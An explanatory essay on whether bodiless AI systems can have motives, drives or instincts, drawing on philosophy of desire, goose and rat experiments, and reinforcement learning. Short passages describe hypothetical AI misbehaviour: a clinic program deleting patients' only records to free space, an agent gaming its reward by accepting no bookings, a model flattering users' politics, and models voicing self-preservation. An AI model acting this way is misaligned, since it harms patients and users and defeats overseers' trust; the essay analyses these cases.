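# Motivation and instinct in artificial agents without bodies

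## What are motives, drives and instincts, and what is an AI without a body?

Motivation is the set of processes that produce motives, choose among them and turn them into behaviour. Psychologists and biologists have studied it mostly in animals, where it starts from the body. A person who has not eaten since morning runs low on energy, feels hungry, goes to the kitchen and makes a sandwich. A computer program has no stomach and no hunger, but a chess program still moves a knight, and a language model (a program trained on text, like the one behind ChatGPT) can work through a long software repair without step-by-step guidance. What, if anything, moves these programs to act?

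Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, traces to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume the view that action requires both beliefs about how things are and what would change them, and a desire to change them. On this view, a desire is defined by its role in producing action, not by any particular feeling. If this is right, it hardly matters whether a program feels hungry, only whether something inside it plays the role that hunger plays. Many philosophers think this view is wrong or incomplete, and their reasons depend on distinctions that everyday speech doesn't make clearly.

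### The vocabulary

A motive is a state that specifies something to achieve or avoid and tends to select and guide action accordingly. Wanting a sandwich is a motive because it specifies an outcome and leads the person to go to the fridge, or to the shop if the fridge is empty. A drive is a broader, standing push towards a kind of outcome, such as food or safety. It does not determine the particular actions, so hunger can lead someone to make a sandwich, book a restaurant or steal food.

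An instinct is a built-in, unlearned disposition to respond in a set way to a kind of situation, so it fixes much more of the action than a motive does. A newborn baby, for example, cries in discomfort without being taught to. A reflex is simpler still. It links a trigger directly to a response, with no represented goal in between, as when the leg kicks after a doctor taps the knee. A motive and an instinct can produce exactly the same movement, so telling them apart requires tests that change the situation.

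A need is a condition a system must meet to keep existing or functioning, whether or not it wants to. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone knew to want it, and a smoker may badly want a cigarette that the body doesn't need. In animals, though, needs and drives usually occur together. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull based a theory of learning on this link, in which a bodily need produces a drive and the animal learns whatever behaviour reduces that drive. Much of the doubt about motives in machines comes from this view, since a system with no bodily needs seems to have no source of drives.

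An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and a subgoal because it serves another goal. If someone buys a train ticket to see an old friend, seeing the friend is the final goal and getting the ticket is a subgoal. The same goal can be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a father wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because worrying would keep him awake.

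### What makes something a desire

Philosophers mostly discuss motives under the heading of desire. They agree that a person who wants tea tends to make some, enjoy the thought of it and judge that tea would be a good idea, but they dispute which of these effects, if any, makes the state a desire.

The most widely held theory defines desire in terms of action. On this theory, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. By this definition, a program has desires if it reliably chooses the actions that, according to its own information, lead to some result, whether or not it feels anything. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies the theory to the characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character is a language model with added software that stores the character's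 memories and goals as ordinary sentences and gives the model the relevant ones whenever it has to plan. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their suggestions into the plan. These conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider that enough for a desire on the action theory.

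Critics think the theory attributes desires to people who don't have them. Dennis Stampe's example is a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way. He is disposed to do it but does not want to. Ruth Millikan's and David Papineau's versions of the theory avoid this problem because they count a state as a desire for an outcome only if its function is to produce that outcome, and no belief about double faults has the function of causing them. Warren Quinn's "Radioman" is a harder case. He is disposed to turn on any radio he finds off but, as Smithies and Weiss describe him, is not disposed to feel attracted to doing so. He seems more like someone with a compulsion than someone who wants to hear the radio.

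Because of cases like these, some philosophers hold that to desire an outcome is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to obtain and displeasure when it seems not to. On this theory, a machine that cannot feel has no desires, however well it plans. Galen Strawson supports the theory with imaginary creatures called Weather Watchers, which Tan also discusses in *Can machines have desires?* They cannot move, but sunshine fills them with hope and cloud with despair, and it seems natural to say that they want sunshine. The main objection is that pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what one wants, in which case it cannot also be the wanting. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that one can conceive of an agent who acts purely out of duty and takes no pleasure in it.

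A third theory holds that to want something is to judge it good or, in Stampe and Graham Oddie's version, for it to appear good, much as a face appears familiar. A machine with desires would then have to represent outcomes as good as well as steer towards them. One objection is that rats seem to want to get away from cats, though it is doubtful that a rat represents anything as good. David Lewis found a more technical problem. In standard decision theory, a rational agent revises beliefs and desires by different rules in response to new evidence, so equating the strength of a desire with the strength of a belief in goodness leads to contradictions. Defenders have responded by reformulating the theory.

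The newest of the main theories comes from neuroscience. Timothy Schroeder, building on Fred Dretske, argues that action, pleasure and other familiar signs of desire share a cause in the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system, which drives a form of unconscious learning. On this account, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A suitable learning program could therefore have desires without moving or feeling. Tan draws that conclusion for a standard design in which one component chooses actions and another evaluates how things are going and sends back a correction. Many find the theory hard to accept because it allows a creature to desire sunny days without enjoying them or doing anything to bring them about. The theory is also awkward to apply to present-day AI. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a chatbot's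 network doesn't change while people use it, so a strict reading of the theory places desire in the training and leaves it unclear what the finished program has.

Other theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls holistic, hold that a creature desires something if it shows enough of the usual signs, rather than one defining feature. Under these theories, machines are borderline cases because they show some of the signs and not others, which is probably how most people would describe them.

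The definition of a motive given earlier is closest to the action theory, since it requires a represented outcome that guides action and does not require feeling. So a program might have motives even if it is unclear whether it has desires in a fuller sense. The philosopher Patrick Butlin makes a similar distinction. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), he accepts that many systems built on language models are agents, but holds that to have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Smallville's party planner fails the second condition because its designers wrote the goal in. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, raises the unsettled question of whether these conditions are necessary for desire or merely typical of human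 desire.

### Three ways to lack a body

Whether an AI has a body depends on what counts as having one, and researchers do not agree on that. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, distinguished six notions of embodiment. The loosest requires only that an agent and its surroundings be able to affect each other, while a far stricter one applies only to living systems that produce and maintain themselves. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complained that nobody seemed able to give a definition that excluded trivial cases, such as merely being situated in a complex environment.

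In discussions of motivation, people who call an AI "non-embodied" tend to mean one of three things. They may mean that it has no physical body that moves through space. All software runs on physical chips, but a program can move from one set of chips to another. They may also mean that it can't sense its surroundings or act on them, or that there is nothing it must maintain to survive. An animal must keep its temperature, energy and water within certain ranges, a process called homeostasis, or it dies.

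These come apart, as four kinds of system show.

| System | Physical body | Senses and means of action | Something to maintain to survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess program | No | Only the position on the board and the legal moves | No |
| Language model with software tools | No | Yes: it reads files and web pages, writes and runs code | No |
| Simulated creature | No, though it may have a simulated one | Yes, inside its simulated world | Only if its makers program it in |
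| Robot | Yes | Yes: cameras, motors, grippers | In part: a battery and working parts, which people usually look after |

The chess program comes closest to lacking a body in every sense, and it is also the machine whose wants people most firmly deny. *Desire homuncularism* offers an explanation, using the Go program AlphaGo as its example. AlphaGo has a very complex model of the game, but its goal is "thin", like a thermostat's, and connects with almost nothing beyond the board. The same may be true of language models, which would make them, in the philosopher Keith Frankish's phrase, "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot but want nothing. If this explanation is right, lacking a body is irrelevant, and a robot with an equally thin goal would care no more than AlphaGo does.

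Language models with tools are the most important case in practice. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that text alone gives such a system enough room to act. People now do much through text, and they see no reason why a person who acted only through text would lack beliefs and desires. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and programming tools, already break a large objective into subgoals, write the code, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Developers can also connect a language model to a robot. Google did this in 2023 with PaLM-E, whose arm would pick a bag of potato chips from the objects on a counter when asked. The arm gives the model a body and a new way to act, but it changes little in the last column of the table, because the model is no worse off if the arm breaks.

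Every program needs electricity to run, but a language model ordinarily does nothing to secure its supply, and after a power cut an operator can restart it from a stored file with nothing lost. No animal can be restarted this way. A non-embodied AI is an AI system that runs as software and has no body of its own to maintain, though it may act through computers and tools. Some philosophers hold that only living things have needs in the full sense, and for them the last column is decisive.

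### How developers make a language model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network, which is a large web of adjustable numerical connections, processes a huge amount of text, often trillions of words. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on all the tokens before it, and an automatic procedure adjusts the connections to make its predictions more accurate. After "To be or not to", a trained network gives "be" a high probability. The resulting network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers first train it further on sample conversations. Then people or other AI systems rate its answers, and developers commonly use the ratings for reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out responses and a numerical reward makes the behaviour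 that preceded it more or less likely. The most advanced models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The reward for this training often depends on whether the final result is correct, such as whether code passes its tests.

The difference between training by prediction and training by reinforcement matters for motivation. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while systems trained by supervised learning, which learn the right output for each input, are not. Only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output leads to, so only it produces systems that use the effects of one step on the next to do well over a whole episode. Predicting the next token is supervised learning, and a finished chatbot has been through both kinds of training.

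Pretraining rewards prediction, but it doesn't follow that a language model only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. Language models also go through later training, and the objective that shaped a system is not a complete description of what the system does. Similarly, a reward signal in reinforcement learning can shape a model's behaviour without the model representing the reward, let alone wanting it.

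## How can one tell a motive from an instinct?

Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, gave the name "fixed action pattern" to an unlearned sequence of movements that a particular cue triggers and that then runs to its end. The usual example is a greylag goose retrieving an egg that has rolled out of her nest on the ground. *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), by Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, describes how she looks at the egg, stretches her neck over it, tucks the underside of her beak behind it and draws it back, moving her beak from side to side to keep the egg on course. To an observer, she seems to want her egg back.

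But if someone takes the egg away halfway through, the goose carries on, drawing her head all the way to the nest with nothing under her beak. The side-to-side movements stop, because the rolling egg was steering them, but the pull continues, so only part of the act responds to how things are going. If the egg instead slips away from her, she returns to the nest, sees it still lying outside and repeats the whole movement. The sight of an egg outside the nest is enough to set the movement off again, so the repetition need not be persistence towards a goal.

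Geese will also try to retrieve golf balls, door knobs and beer cans, and one chose to roll a volleyball instead of an egg. Tinbergen found something similar in the stickleback, a small fish whose males turn red underneath in the breeding season and attack other males that enter their territory. The males attacked even very crude models with a red belly, and preferred a redder model to a real rival. Being fooled is not in itself a sign of instinct, since a hunter who wants a duck may shoot at a decoy. But the hunter stops once he sees that it is wooden, while the goose keeps pulling even when there is no egg.

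Lorenz listed six characteristics of a fixed action pattern:

- It is stereotyped, with the same movements in the same order.
- It is complex, which separates it from a reflex.
- Every member of the species of a given sex or age shows it when sufficiently aroused.
- A specific cue releases it.
- Once triggered, it runs to completion whatever changes around the animal.
- It does not depend on experience, so it is complete the first time.

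Only the fifth of these directly rules out guidance by a goal. The others mostly concern how uniform the behaviour is and where it came from, and a universal, unlearned behaviour could still serve an outcome that the animal represents. Telling a motive from an instinct therefore involves asking separately where a behaviour came from and what controls it now.

Even the clearest fixed action patterns depend partly on the animal's internal state. The longer an animal goes without performing one, the easier it is to trigger, until it may appear with no cue. Male ring doves kept away from their own species will court a pigeon, then a human hand, and eventually the empty space in their box. So an instinct can have something like a drive behind it, even though the movements stay the same.

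### Are instincts fixed, and are they innate?

William James argued in "What Is an Instinct?" (1887) that an animal with a memory comes to expect what its instinctive acts lead to, and that this expectation can strengthen the impulse or hold it back. An insect that never sees its eggs hatch must lay them without foreseeing the result, but James thought a hen that has already raised one brood can hardly sit on her second clutch in the same ignorance. He also held that habits can narrow an instinct to particular objects and that some instincts fade if nothing calls them out at the right age. James relied on scattered observations rather than controlled experiments, but his account allows an instinct to develop into a motive. Abraham Maslow claimed in the 1950s that humans no longer have instincts because they can override them. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Maslow would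 not call anything an instinct if the individual could override it.

In 1953, Daniel Lehrman attacked the distinction between innate and learned behaviour. Ethologists commonly showed that a behaviour was innate by raising an animal without the chance to practise it. For example, young birds reared in devices that held their wings still flew normally when released at the age they would usually start flying. Lehrman objected that such an experiment rules out only the experience that the experimenter withheld. A newly hatched chick pecks without practice, but Zing-Yang Kuo had seen the heartbeat of embryos in the egg move their heads up and down long before hatching, which might contribute to the later pecking movement. Lehrman argued that when researchers call pecking innate, they stop asking how it develops. His critique did not show that pecking is learned in the ordinary sense, and Lorenz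 later answered that one can still ask whether the information behind a behaviour came from evolution or from the individual's own life.

It is hard to say whether a language model's dispositions are learned or built in. Everything its network can do comes from training, so in one sense it has no instincts. But a disposition such as refusing certain requests is in place before the finished model's first conversation, so it looks built in to users. The answer depends on whether training counts as part of the model's life or as part of how developers make it.

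Keller and Marian Breland came to instinct through their work on learning. They had studied under B. F. Skinner, the psychologist best known for showing how rewards shape behaviour, and then set up a business training animals for shows and advertisements. Breland and Breland's *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes how behaviour they had trained successfully later broke down. Raccoons learned to drop coins into a box for a bank's advertisement, but as the rewards became less frequent, they began rubbing the coins together and dipping them in and out of the slot, much as raccoons handle food in water. Pigs that had learned to put wooden coins in a piggy bank began dropping them, pushing them into the dirt with their snouts and tossing them in the air, as pigs do when they dig for food. These actions brought no reward and delayed the food that the animals would have got for the trained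 action.

The Brelands named this "instinctive drift". It counts against the idea that a trainer can attach any response to any reward, and it shows an instinct interfering with the outcome the animal was working for. The cue also mattered. Raccoons that learned to put a basketball through a hoop did not drift, presumably because a raccoon can't wash a basketball the way it washes a crayfish. The evidence comes from trainers' experience with many animals, not a controlled comparison, so it can't establish exactly what caused the change.

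### The outcome-devaluation test

Psychologists have a more direct way to find out whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. They change how much the outcome is worth to the animal and see whether the action changes too. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for a particular food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of it or by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
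3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.
4. The experimenter compares its pressing with that of rats for which the food has kept its value.

The third step has to be run without food, because otherwise the rat might press the lever, taste the food, feel disgusted and learn on the spot to press less. Without food, the rat can press less only by combining two things it already knows, that pressing produces this food and that the food is now nasty.

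Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for another possibility, that a sick rat might press less for any food. Their rats worked for one food and received another free. One group then acquired an aversion to the food they had worked for, and a second group to the free food. In both experiments, the first group pressed less than the second. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so nausea alone could not explain the difference.

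Christopher Adams then varied the amount of training in a 1982 experiment, which *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes in detail. Every lever press earned food, and training ended after either 100 or 500 rewards. Half of each group then acquired an aversion to the food. When the lever delivered nothing, the averse rats trained with 100 rewards pressed significantly less than their controls, but those trained with 500 pressed about as much as theirs. When the lever began to deliver food again, all the averse rats pressed less than the controls, which shows that the long-trained rats had kept pressing even though they disliked the food.

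Psychologists call behaviour of this kind a habit, a learned response that a situation triggers whatever the response will now achieve. A habit works like an instinct but, like a motive, is learned. Failing the devaluation test therefore shows that the outcome's current value isn't controlling the behaviour, but not that the behaviour is innate.

Habits depend on more than repetition. In another of Adams's experiments, as Nelson reports, rats made 500 lever presses but earned only 100 rewards. Those trained over two days still responded to devaluation, while those trained over ten days did not. The reward schedule also matters. Rats tend to remain sensitive to the food's value when more pressing brings more food, and they lose that sensitivity sooner when the passage of time limits how often food is available. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats that had learned several actions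 for different foods stayed sensitive even after extended training. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reports that, across the devaluation studies it surveys, many actions never became habitual despite extensive practice.

Habits have been especially hard to create in people. A 2009 experiment with 31 participants found that three days of practice made them less sensitive to devaluation than one day did. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce such an effect, two of which repeated the original study. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 practice trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. Those with more practice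 were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal. Either habits form more slowly in people than in rats, or people who know they are in an experiment can easily suppress them.

Another test changes what an action leads to instead of what the outcome is worth. In a 1998 experiment by Anthony Dickinson and colleagues, which Nelson also describes, rats pressed two levers for food pellets. The experimenters then began giving them free sugar solution, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever cut down on pressing the one that delayed the sugar, while rats that had earned 360 on each pressed both equally. A motive should pass both this test and the devaluation test, because an agent that acts for an outcome should change its action when it learns that the action no longer helps.

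Neither test gives a simple yes or no. Rats that pass the devaluation test usually press less but do not stop. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, from the course Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, explains this by applying "habitual" to processes rather than whole actions. Both a habitual and a goal-directed process can drive one lever press, and devaluation weakens only the latter. Work on the rat brain supports this. When Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily shut down a small region of the frontal cortex in overtrained rats, the rats became sensitive to the food's value again. They had kept their knowledge of what the lever produced, but something had been preventing them from using it, so an agent can fail the test and still represent the goal.

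### How a machine could pass or fail

In reinforcement learning one can see exactly why some agents respond to devaluation and others do not. Many programs store a number, Q(s, a), which estimates how much reward will eventually follow from action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the program adjusts this estimate in proportion to an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. As Butlin explains, the rule passes credit back along a sequence of actions, so a program can learn to take a step that brings no immediate reward but leads to one later.

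Suppose pressing a lever produces food and eating the food brings a reward of 1. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the value of eating settles at 1 and the value of pressing at 0.9. If the agent then eats the food elsewhere and is poisoned, the value of eating falls, but the value of pressing stays at 0.9 because the agent updates it only when it presses again. The agent therefore goes back to the lever and presses it, as an overtrained rat does.

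An agent with a model of its surroundings can predict, before acting, that pressing leads to food and that the food is now harmful, so it has no reason to press. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* put a simulated agent that could either act from habit or look ahead through the rats' experiment, changing the value of the food from +1 to −1. Looking ahead takes time, and the agent did it only when the likely improvement was worth the delay. Like the rats, it responded to devaluation after moderate training but not after long training.

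The program with stored values fails the devaluation test but still counts as an agent by Butlin's standard. Something closer to a motive requires the ability to search ahead using a model of the environment. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems with this ability have a form of agency that can reasonably be called acting for reasons. Developers can train either kind of system by reward, so knowing how they trained a program doesn't settle which kind it is.

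The same reasoning applies beyond food and levers. *Agency from a causal perspective* identifies a system's goal by the changes it adapts to. If a language model shifts its answers to match each user's politics, its goal might be to please the user or to get more reward. To tell which, one would have to test the model in a situation where pleasing the user no longer brings reward.

### Consciousness and malleability

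Being conscious and being open to change are properties that vary independently, but people often combine them to distinguish motives from instincts. They describe motives as conscious and open to change, and instincts as unconscious and fixed.

An addict's craving may be intensely conscious and very hard to change, even when the person wishes they didn't have it. Part of what drives the addict may be a strong motive that responds to outcomes, rather than an automatic routine. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation and Induces Habitual Control in Rats* compared 11 rats given cocaine with 11 that were not, and the cocaine group went on to press for a devalued food, a sign of habit. But *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* tested rats with two levers that produced different foods, and the cocaine-exposed rats shifted away from the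 devalued one as readily as the others. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, too, habit may not be the explanation. De Wit and colleagues suggest that when people with compulsions fail devaluation tests, the cause may be weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits.

Habits can be unconscious yet easy to change. Nelson quotes a man in a diary study who set out to fetch his car, passed through the back porch and found that he had put on his gardening boots and jacket. He had not consciously decided to garden, but he could retrain a habit like this fairly easily, for instance by keeping the boots somewhere else or using the front door for a few weeks. Built-in responses can also be conscious. Someone standing on the glass floor of a tall tower may feel afraid while knowing that the floor will hold.

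So neither consciousness nor malleability distinguishes a motive from an instinct. Malleability also comes in several forms, since a response can change with practice, with new information, or with thinking about whether one wants to have it. A habit changes with practice but is slow to respond to information. A craving for a drug may respond to information about where to find the drug but hardly at all to the belief that one would be better off without it.

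Being conscious of a motive can also mean two different things, feeling it or being able to report it. A hungry baby presumably feels hunger but cannot say so. Adults can report their motives sincerely and confidently and still be wrong. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality, and when asked directly, almost all of them denied that position had influenced them.

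A language model's reports of what it wants are even weaker evidence, because its training text includes countless passages in which people describe what they want. *Agency from a causal perspective* notes that current language models express a desire for self-preservation. A model might express this desire without having any state that guides its actions towards staying in operation. Even if it has such a state, it might not feel anything. Butlin separates these questions in his slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, asking what makes a state represent something as good or bad and leaving consciousness aside.

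### Applying the tests to machines

Butlin discusses Fred Dretske's reason for denying that a thermostat has even a rudimentary goal. A thermostat has an internal state that goes with low temperature and switches on the heating, but its designer built in the connection between the state and the behaviour, and Dretske holds that an agent must have learned it. The behavioural tests also exclude the thermostat, without relying on its history, because it lets the room go cold if a lamp warms its sensor and keeps heating the house if everyone leaves for a month.

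The chess program is harder to classify. It will try to capture the opponent's queen, but if it finds a reply that would make the capture lose the game, it plays something else. It therefore passes the devaluation test for capturing the queen, which is a subgoal. The test can't be applied to winning in the same way, because nothing that could happen on the board would make winning worthless to the program. The rat's test has a similar limit. Devaluing the food works only because the rat still wants to avoid nausea. The test shows how an outcome is connected to other things that matter to the agent, so it cannot by itself test a final goal.

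The obvious devaluation test for a language model with tools is to tell it halfway through a task that nobody needs the result. But if it stops, it may only be following a new instruction. A better experiment would leave evidence in its files that the result has become useless, such as a note that the customer has cancelled, and see whether the model draws the conclusion unprompted. Researchers would still want to examine the network's internals as well as its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* because, they write, there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. The entries for the language model below describe what these systems commonly do.

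| Test | Thermostat | Chess program | Language model with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Represented goal | A set temperature, which a person chooses | Checkmate, as the rules define it | A task in its instructions and written plans; less clear inside the network |
| Response to new beliefs | None beyond the sensor reading | Recalculates after every move, but only about the board | Often changes its plan after an error message or a new document |
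| Devaluation | Keeps heating when nobody needs the warmth | Drops a subgoal that no longer helps, but never the aim of winning | Usually stops when told to; stopping unprompted is the stronger test |
| Change by learning | None | In training, if it learns at all | In training; during use, only through the conversation and saved notes |
| Change by reflection | None | None | Can revise plans and subgoals in writing; unclear for final goals |

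## Could a designed agent run on instincts alone?

Hume held that beliefs alone don't lead to action. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman (2009), in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, interprets this as a point about control. An agent could do many things next, and facts alone don't determine which. A route planner can work out that one road leads to the coast and another to the hills, but it has no basis for recommending either until someone enters a destination.

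Every agent needs some mechanism for selecting among possible actions, but the mechanism does not have to be a motive. An automatic door opens when its sensor detects movement and otherwise stays shut, and it has no internal state that specifies a goal. In principle, an agent could run entirely on built-in responses like this, but its designers would have to anticipate the situations it will meet.

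Suppose a program schedules appointments for a group of clinics. It has no body, but it needs disk space to save bookings. Its designers expected the disk to fill up slowly with old activity logs, but one clinic retired its own computers and copied twenty years of patient records onto the shared disk. The disk now has less than 5% of its space left, and its oldest files are the only copies of some of those records.

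### Reflexes alone

The simplest version of the program has a rule that deletes the oldest files whenever free space falls below 5%. The rule worked for years because the oldest files were always logs. Now the oldest files are patient records, and the program deletes those too. Like the goose that keeps pulling after someone has taken her egg away, the program can't detect its mistake, because no part of it represents what the deletions are for.

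Reflexes can produce useful behaviour without representing the benefit. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early book-length work on AI safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a primitive cell that swims at random until a mutation makes it change direction whenever the water gets too hot. The cell then tends to end up in cooler water, although nothing in it represents cooler water.

He also imagines an adding machine that thrives whenever it turns a number into 67. It has inherited separate reflexes to add 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, so an observer would reasonably conclude that it is aiming at 67. But when it meets 61, for which it has no suitable reflex, it adds 8 and gets 69. If 68 becomes the useful number, every reflex has to change separately, whereas a machine that stored the target and calculated the difference would need only one change.

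Adding more reflexes helps only with situations that someone has thought of. If ten yes-or-no features of a situation matter, there are 1,024 combinations, and with fifty features there are more than a quadrillion. One rule can cover many combinations, but designers need to know in advance which features matter. The clinic program's designers could easily have written a rule to protect patient records if they had imagined them arriving on that disk. Reflexes alone therefore suit a fuse or an automatic door much better than a program whose surroundings other people keep changing.

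### Reflexes that create goals

A reflex can produce a goal instead of a movement, and the agent then pursues that goal flexibly. Sloman calls this architecture-based motivation, because the goals result from how the agent is built. He contrasts it with the widespread assumption that all motivation is reward-based, meaning that an agent adopts a goal only because it expects a reward.

His example is a very simple design. It works as follows in a robot that has just seen a ball roll off a table:

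1. The robot's perceptual system builds a description of what happened and stores it with descriptions of other things it has seen.
2. From time to time, another mechanism picks one of these descriptions and copies it into a separate store of desires.
3. When the robot has nothing else to do, it takes an item from the store of desires and passes it to a planner.
4. The planner looks for actions that would make the description true. In this case, the robot could pick up the ball, put it on the table and push it.

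The robot never calculates whether a rolling ball would do it any good. A reflex copies the description from the first store to the second without adding any information. The rest of the system treats "the ball rolls off the table" as a record of something that happened when it is in the first store, and as something to bring about when it is in the second. The robot doesn't need a number that goes up when it succeeds, or any expectation of enjoying the result.

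The result is still a motive, and the robot can pursue it flexibly. If the table is too high, the planner can look for a lower one. The robot wants the ball to roll because of its history, not because it expects to gain anything. Sloman suggests that evolution could favour such mechanisms in animals because a young animal that tries things out for no reason of its own picks up knowledge and skills that prove useful much later, whether or not it knows they will.

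Sloman's design shows that motives can exist without rewards. A defender of reward-based motivation could reply that achieving a goal is itself a reward, but if "reward" means only that the agent got what it was trying to get, this is true of any goal and doesn't explain where goals come from. A more serious problem is that the design doesn't guarantee good motives. A robot that copies its perceptions indiscriminately into its store of desires could get a terrible goal from seeing a fire, so something has to filter what goes in.

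In the clinic program, a reflex of this kind would respond to the shortage by creating a goal, such as having 100 gigabytes free. A planner would then compare ways to achieve it, including deleting files, compressing them, moving them to another disk and asking an administrator for more space. This is a clear improvement on a fixed rule, because the program can still act sensibly if there are no old logs left to delete. But the goal concerns only free space, so deleting the patient records would be an acceptable way to achieve it unless the program had another goal or constraint that counted against doing so. The program can choose how to free up space, but the goal itself is still triggered automatically. The program would pursue it even if the clinics were about to replace the program and nobody needed the disk.

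### Innate drives that train learned motives

The next design also starts from something fixed, but uses it to guide learning. It is based on a theory of the brain by Steven Byrnes, described in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* as a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a "steering subsystem", which is mostly fixed by the genes, and a "learning subsystem", which starts with no knowledge and learns during the animal's life. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem and takes up less than a tenth of the human brain. Byrnes presents the theory as his best understanding, and neuroscientists have not reached a consensus on it.

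The steering subsystem can act directly. In mice, a dark shape expanding overhead triggers running, which is useful because a mouse that had to learn about hawks from experience might die in its first encounter with one. But fixed circuits like these have no access to abstract ideas such as debt or popularity, or even to the idea of a particular cake, so it is unclear how they could give a person the goal of ordering one.

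Byrnes's *Value loading in the human brain* describes someone who tries Swedish princess cake for the first time, expecting it to be fairly nice. Fixed circuits respond to the taste much more strongly than the learning subsystem had predicted, and they send back a correction. From then on, the learned idea of eating this cake comes with a prediction that it will be very good.

The brain keeps thoughts it rates highly and tends to drop the others. An idle thought about the cake gets a slightly favourable rating. A workable plan to get some cake is rated higher, because such plans more often lead to cake, and a decision to carry out the plan is rated higher still. The person's thoughts therefore tend to move from daydreaming to phoning the bakery. The genes specified a response to certain tastes, and learning turned it into a motive involving a bakery, a telephone and next week's party.

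Unlike Sloman's design, this one uses reward, but the drives don't have to cover every situation. They need to detect only a few basic things, and learning can attach the resulting motives to almost anything the agent can think about. Byrnes believes that all human motives ultimately come from the steering subsystem, including those people attribute to their better selves. On his account, a hunger striker's wish to eat and wish to resist both come from innate drives, the second from social ones, even though the striker might say that instinct makes them want to eat and reason makes them refuse.

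A designed agent might not need the same drives as an animal. Byrnes thinks that an AI which learns from scratch probably needs something like curiosity at first, because otherwise it would never find out enough to become competent. Once it understands its surroundings, it can look for information to help with its other goals, and its designers might be able to switch off the original drive. He is sceptical about giving a powerful robot a built-in desire to recharge its battery. In a comment on *Value loading in the human brain*, he says he would prefer it to recharge only as a means to an end, such as doing what its supervisor wants.

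Suppose the clinic program had learned in this way, with a positive signal when a patient was seen on time and a negative one when a booking failed. After a few full disks, it would learn to avoid running low on space. It would probably also have learned to protect patient records if missing records had led to missed appointments, but it might have learned that old files don't matter if every old file in training was a useless log. The designers could not tell which it had learned from the reward signal, because the same signal can produce either motive.

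An agent can also learn the reward signal too well. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that training of this kind tends to produce an agent whose motives match the signal so closely that it exploits the signal's errors. For instance, the clinic program might discover that it can avoid failed bookings by not accepting any.

### Reasoning from final goals

Yudkowsky defended the opposite approach, in which a machine has no instincts and works out everything it should do from its final goals. His main example is retaliation. When someone gets punched in the nose, adrenaline flows and their hands form fists before they have time to think. A young AI in the same position might only conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. To decide to hit back, it would have to understand that the attacker meant to do damage, that people avoid hitting those who hit back, and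 that avoiding future damage would serve its goals.

He gives two reasons why humans have a retaliation instinct instead of this "retaliation logic". First, evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so it could build a fighting response piece by piece but could not have produced an argument about deterrence, which is useless until it is complete. The instinct also appeared long before general intelligence, and nobody has found genes that store abstract knowledge. Second, neurons work at about 200 steps a second, so a brain that has to respond quickly can take only a few steps in a row. It makes up for this by doing trillions of things at once and by having many of its answers ready.

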